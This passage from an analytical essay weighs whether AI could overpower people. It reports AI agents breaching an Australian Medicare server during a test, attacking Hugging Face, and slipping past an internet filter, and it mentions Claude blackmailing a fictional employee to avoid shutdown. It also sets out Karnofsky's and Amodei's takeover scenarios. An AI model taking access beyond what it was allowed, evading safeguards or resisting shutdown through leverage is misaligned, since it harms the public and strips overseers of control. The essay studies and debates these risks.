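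Another objection is that people can keep their rights after institutions stop needing them. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote and often do well out of governments. But pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to grow old, so people whom institutions do need have reasons to defend pensioners. This support would be weaker if AI did nearly all the work.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own models to make the ratings, and "leads" still means working under human supervision. Most importantly, the figure doesn't measure how much control the supervisors have. A supervisor who rejects half of what Claude proposes has a good deal of control over that 26%, while one who approves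 everything unread has almost none. To show which is closer to the truth, Anthropic would have to publish how often its staff overrule Claude and whether they turn out to be right.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is doubtful if people react to what goes wrong along the way. Who reacted, and how quickly, varied a lot in 2026.

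### Eighty-eight days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI had, for an internal test, asked it to find information about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server.

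| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
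| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

(Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 88 days that passed before the portal went offline. It found the incident only when it reviewed what it described as billions of test and training runs. No staff could read that many, so software presumably did most of the sifting. People with AI tools found something they would otherwise have missed, but they found it eight weeks late. OpenAI attributed the next four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", then wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.

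The government's own systems had not detected anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying an investigation would examine why. After the email arrived, government staff waited until after the weekend to start checking the report. They rated the incident "low" in impact. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, heard of it about half an hour before the portal went offline.

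The rating was defensible. The agent saw aggregate statistics, file names and parts of internal program files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or kept any access. If it had shut down a hospital, someone would have noticed within minutes, so institutions would respond faster to serious harm than they did here. But they may respond more slowly to an agent that tries to hide. This one was looking for an answer to a question and seems to have made no effort to conceal what it did.

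Some of the delay is easy to remedy. Australia plans AI legislation for 2027, which may require companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the access and for the company's handling of the response. A legal deadline would shorten the four weeks between discovery and notification, but not the eight weeks before discovery.

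### The training pauses

The laboratories acted faster when they were stopping their own machines. On 20 July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI learned that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it, which nobody in Australia could have done. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

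OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

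These decisions count against the idea that competition always prevents a company from slowing down, since OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals carried on. The decisions also support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, because the models were as capable during the pause as before it, but their owner could still stop them from acting.

An owner can impose a pause within days because it owns the machines and needs nobody's permission. It also chooses what to pause, for how long, and whom to tell. OpenAI let its largest training run go ahead on 28 August, at least 16 days after its security team learned of the Medicare breach and 13 days before the Australian government heard of it.

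## Which dangers pit AI against one person and which against everyone

Persuasion, fraud and emotional dependence usually reach people one at a time, so Harris's image of a supercomputer pointed at a single brain is roughly accurate for these dangers. Someone who gets a message from a charming stranger may not know that an AI is behind it, and can't pause that AI as OpenAI could. The image fits a takeover poorly, because AI systems would have to overcome everybody to gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

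### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models from four companies with that of people of varying skill. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages with a person or an AI that argued for the statement, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

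| Who did the persuading | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion contest | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 leading competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two further sessions of 4 hours | 9.7 |
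| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, lost to the AI. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by about four points in that round.

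The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI had led because it gave people more information, not because it understood them better than a champion debater does. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

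Five or six debaters typing at the same time could match the AI's word count, but the reader would still wait a minute and a half for each reply. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage was more in speed than in quality, and adding people does little to offset that.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

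These results come from paid volunteers who wrote to strangers and had little at stake. A friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better than either the debaters or the AI. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect, as had the effects of both the AI and the humans on donations. One conversation with an AI therefore seems to have little lasting effect on somebody's views. The experiments didn't test whether a conversation every evening would do much more.

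An AI could, however, hold far more conversations than a person can. The canvassers in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 each in their careers. If Colossus ran the 10 million copies estimated earlier, it could hold 10 million conversations at once, a thousand times as many. But people would have to be willing to talk to it, and most people don't spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger unless they are paid to.

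Voters also hear from rival campaigns, journalists and relatives, and a rival campaign can use the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind the AI would then have its own influence, because it decides which positions its models will argue for. A voter alone can do little about that, but a competitor can offer a different model and a parliament can make rules for all models.

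### Fraud and attachment

A fraudster can succeed without persuading the average person. If one person in a thousand falls for a scam, an AI that writes to ten million people will find ten thousand victims. The AI is therefore up against someone weaker than a typical person, because the scam works on whoever happens to be lonely or distracted that week. A larger population only gives the fraudster more chances, unless people warn each other.

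Romance scams take a lot of work because the fraudster builds a relationship before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes compounds where trafficked or coerced workers each manage dozens of conversations at once. In the paper's experiment, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and an AI for a week and were told that both were human. They trusted the AI more, and did what it asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human.

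Twenty-two people is a very small sample, and doing what somebody asks in an experiment is very different from sending them one's savings. But AI could make romance scams more common even if it is no better at them than people are, because fraudsters would no longer need large numbers of captive workers.

The FBI received 22,364 complaints about scams involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts reported losses from all online crime that year at $20.877 billion, so AI had a known part in about 4% of those losses. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell who or what wrote the messages. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI also thinks its count may be too low.

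The average loss in the AI cases was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for about 70% of the losses involving AI but about 40% of losses overall. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI makes a scam more lucrative.

A scam victim is alone in the conversation, but the money still has to pass through institutions that have seen the same scam before. A bank can delay an unusual payment, and the police can warn the public after the first few complaints. People have less of this protection against emotional dependence, because there may be no payment to delay and they may not want help.

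In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis" (delusions that develop in conversation with a chatbot) as signs that today's models already have a strong psychological influence on some people. He worries that a much more capable AI, after years of getting to know someone, could shape all of that person's opinions, though he gives no measurements to support this warning. The finding that the effect of a single conversation wears off is only slightly reassuring, because the person can talk to an AI companion again the next day. Friends and relatives are most likely to notice a problem, unless the companion has taken up the time the person used to spend with them.

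### Several hundred million copies

An AI that tried to take over would face the banks, the police, the armies and everyone else at once. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI far more intelligent than any human to succeed. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs no more intelligent than people might also succeed if there were enough of them.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Its developers have to train it once, on an enormous number of examples, which takes far more computing power than running one copy. So when the training ends, they have enough computing power to run a great many copies.

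Karnofsky took his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used estimates about the brain to guess what human-level AI would require. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, need 10³⁰ operations to train, and need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 320 \text{ million years}$$

The computing that trained the AI could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky rounds this to "several hundred million" and puts it at 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would also outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

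The figure is a 2022 estimate for a machine that didn't exist, and it depends on the assumptions. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, there would be only 32 million copies, or less than 1% of the working-age population. Existing hardware gives a lower number. If Colossus trained a model for three months at 30% of its peak speed, that much computation could run about 7 million of the copies assumed earlier for a year. These copies would not be the remote workers Karnofsky has in mind, since none of the models Epoch AI tried this autumn met Epoch's standard for an employee.

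Even 10% of the workforce is a minority, so Karnofsky's argument also depends on the number of copies growing. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks their number could reach billions. He compares them to a large and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most of us would worry about such people even if none of them were geniuses.

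Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He states this premise openly and leaves the question of why they would do so for other essays. He therefore argues only that if a population of AIs on this scale turned against people together, the rest of the world might lose. The number of copies is not evidence of how likely they are to turn.

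### A country of geniuses

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser would think if a country of 50 million such people suddenly appeared. Working at ten times human speed, they would do as much thinking in a year as 500 million people, if the work could be divided.

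Amodei's comparison of AI to a country fits takeover better than comparing one brain with a building does. A country has neighbours, who can trade with it, spy on it or form alliances against it. But a country also owns its territory, whereas Amodei's country of AIs would rely on somebody else's building and electricity.

The country of geniuses might also follow orders, and then the danger would come from whoever gave them. If a government or a company used it to seize power, that group and its AI would be set against everyone else. If a malicious person hired a few of the geniuses, the person and the data centre would be on the same side, against the public. Amodei thinks we have been fairly safe from mass murder by individuals partly because people with the necessary skill usually have good careers and a lot to lose. An AI could give that skill to someone without a good career or much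 to lose. He admits that such people may lack the patience for a long project, but he doesn't want to depend on that.

Amodei thinks the country of AIs in the data centre would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over if it chose to try. He rejects the view that an AI would inevitably try, or even that general reasoning shows this is likely. He puts more weight on the many strange ways training has already gone wrong. In one laboratory test, for example, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who was about to shut it down. Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, but many people without a stake in it share his concern.

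### Cats and emus

Maciej Cegłowski replies to this kind of argument that intelligence isn't the same as power. In his talk on Idle Words, he pointed out that Stephen Hawking couldn't have got his unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein was able-bodied, but he would have had to use force instead of physics, and the cat would have fought back. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns, but the birds scattered and the army gave up. An AI on a server would be in a weaker position than the soldiers, because it would have to persuade people to act for it.

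The cat examples describe one owner and one cat on one afternoon. Over a longer period, people decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they breed, using doors, carriers and vets, which other people invented or trained. This supports Cegłowski's other argument, that human ability belongs to civilisation, but it doesn't support the idea that a clever species can't control a less clever one. The emus are a better example, because there were many of them and they spread out. They also faced an opponent who cared about wheat and had no strong need to defeat them.

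Unlike cats and emus, people can read an AI's messages and accept its money, which would help it. Amodei notes that people already do a good deal for others they have never met. Talk alone seems to have limits. In the persuasion experiments, AI moved people by about 13 points on average at first and by about 2 points months later. But an AI could get something done without changing anyone's mind, by offering to pay and asking a thousand people until one agreed.

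### Who can switch it off

People own the data centres and can turn them off. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but it doesn't reassure him much. He expects AI to be used throughout the economy by then, perhaps even controlling robots and weapons, and he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to avoid being shut down. He acknowledges that this is speculation.

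The events of 2026 are some evidence for both sides. OpenAI stopped its most capable models within days when it decided to, but it knew which models to stop, and nothing suggests that they resisted. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks, and an off switch helps only if people know they need to use it and can accept losing what it turns off.

Rival AIs could also hold each other in check, as rival countries do. Karnofsky answers that this would not help if the AIs preferred to cooperate with one another against people, which is true but repeats his premise. Amodei gives a more specific reason for doubt, which is that the same flaw might appear in all the AIs at once, because companies train their models in similar ways and most systems might derive from only a few basic models. He adds that where attacking is easier than defending, a few dangerous AIs could do great harm even if the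 rest were trustworthy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, which fits his worry. But AIs that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share an aim. Two AIs with the same flaw might each try to take control for itself, which would make them rivals. People caught between them might still be in danger, but neither AI could rely on the other's help.

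### Whether the copies would want the same thing

Many copies of an AI are dangerous as a group only if they act together. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that people could lose control only if nearly every powerful AI developed the same sort of long-term goal. They see no reason to expect this from systems whose training rewards them for short tasks.

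GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict the next word of a text. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next word is very easy to predict. A model that optimised its total score over a long text could write "blah" for ever, making a few bad predictions at first but getting almost every later word right. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

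The example is less reassuring now than it was in 2022. AI companies have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a result that comes only after many steps. This makes planning more useful to the model, though a plan to finish a programming job is still very different from a plan to rule the world. Amodei gives another reason to doubt that all models would pursue the same goal. In his company's research, models seem to pick up a wide range of human-like motives from their training text rather than pursue a single narrow goal. Cegłowski made a similar guess in 2016, that an AI obsessed with paperclips would probably spend its time writing poems about them.

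Allies don't need to share the same final goals. Soldiers join an army for many reasons and still fight on the same side, and copies of one model are far more alike than soldiers are. Hundreds of agents acted together in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were all part of one company's test, so the attack is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would join forces. The assumption that AIs would cooperate is the weakest step in the argument from numbers, because without cooperation the several hundred million copies would mostly be working separately on unrelated jobs.

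### Waiting for experiments

Amodei says in his definition that the physical world may slow his geniuses down. Suppose a new machine takes four years of thinking and six years of building and testing prototypes. Amdahl's limit applies again, so designers who thought a hundred times faster would still need slightly more than six years. Other people would also have those six years of building and testing to notice the project.

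The delay matters most for plans that depend on new technology. An AI that earned money, wrote software or hired people would mostly wait for computers and for replies to its messages. An AI could also run many experiments at once where one didn't depend on another. So the slowness of experiments makes a sudden takeover through some new invention less plausible, but it does much less against a slow one that relies on what already exists. (People could also lose control gradually with no AI trying to take it, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.)

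### People with AI against AI alone

Karnofsky compares the number of AIs with the number of people, as though the people had no AI of their own. Barak and Edelman think the contest would instead be between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people who have AI for short-term work, such as writing a program, designing a bridge or finding security flaws. They imagine two companies with AI engineers, one run by a human chief executive and the other by an AI.

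They doubt that the second company would have much of an advantage. A better computer improves a weather forecast for next week but not for a day six months away, because small errors grow until no forecast beats the seasonal average. They believe business and politics are similar, so beyond a certain point more intelligence doesn't produce better long-term plans. As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 above and mayors 0.6. They argue that if raw reasoning ability decided who led well, the people at the top would have scored higher.

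The scores reflect whom boards and voters chose, not necessarily who would have done the job best. They also come from a narrow range of minds, so Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet applies here too. Small differences between people can't show what a very large difference would do. A commenter on the essay added that an AI doesn't need to be better at long-term planning in general, because one plan that nobody expected could be enough.

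Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI could manipulate people much better than people do. They remark that being cleverer hardly helps in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Four years later, the persuasion experiments partly supported them. The AI beat every group of experts, but it lost its lead when it had to write at a human pace, as one would expect if extra intelligence added little.

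Barak and Edelman's argument works only if people with AI can still compete with AI alone. They note that in chess, teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone regularly, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a much stronger program. They presume that the human partner no longer had anything to add. The experiments on people working with AI that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also suggest that a person may have nothing to add to a stronger AI.

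A company can't see its competitors' plans the way a chess program sees the board, and it can't go back a year and try a different strategy. If an AI takeover is like chess, people will eventually add nothing to the AI tools they use, but if it is like forecasting the weather, even a very intelligent planner will often be wrong about what happens next.
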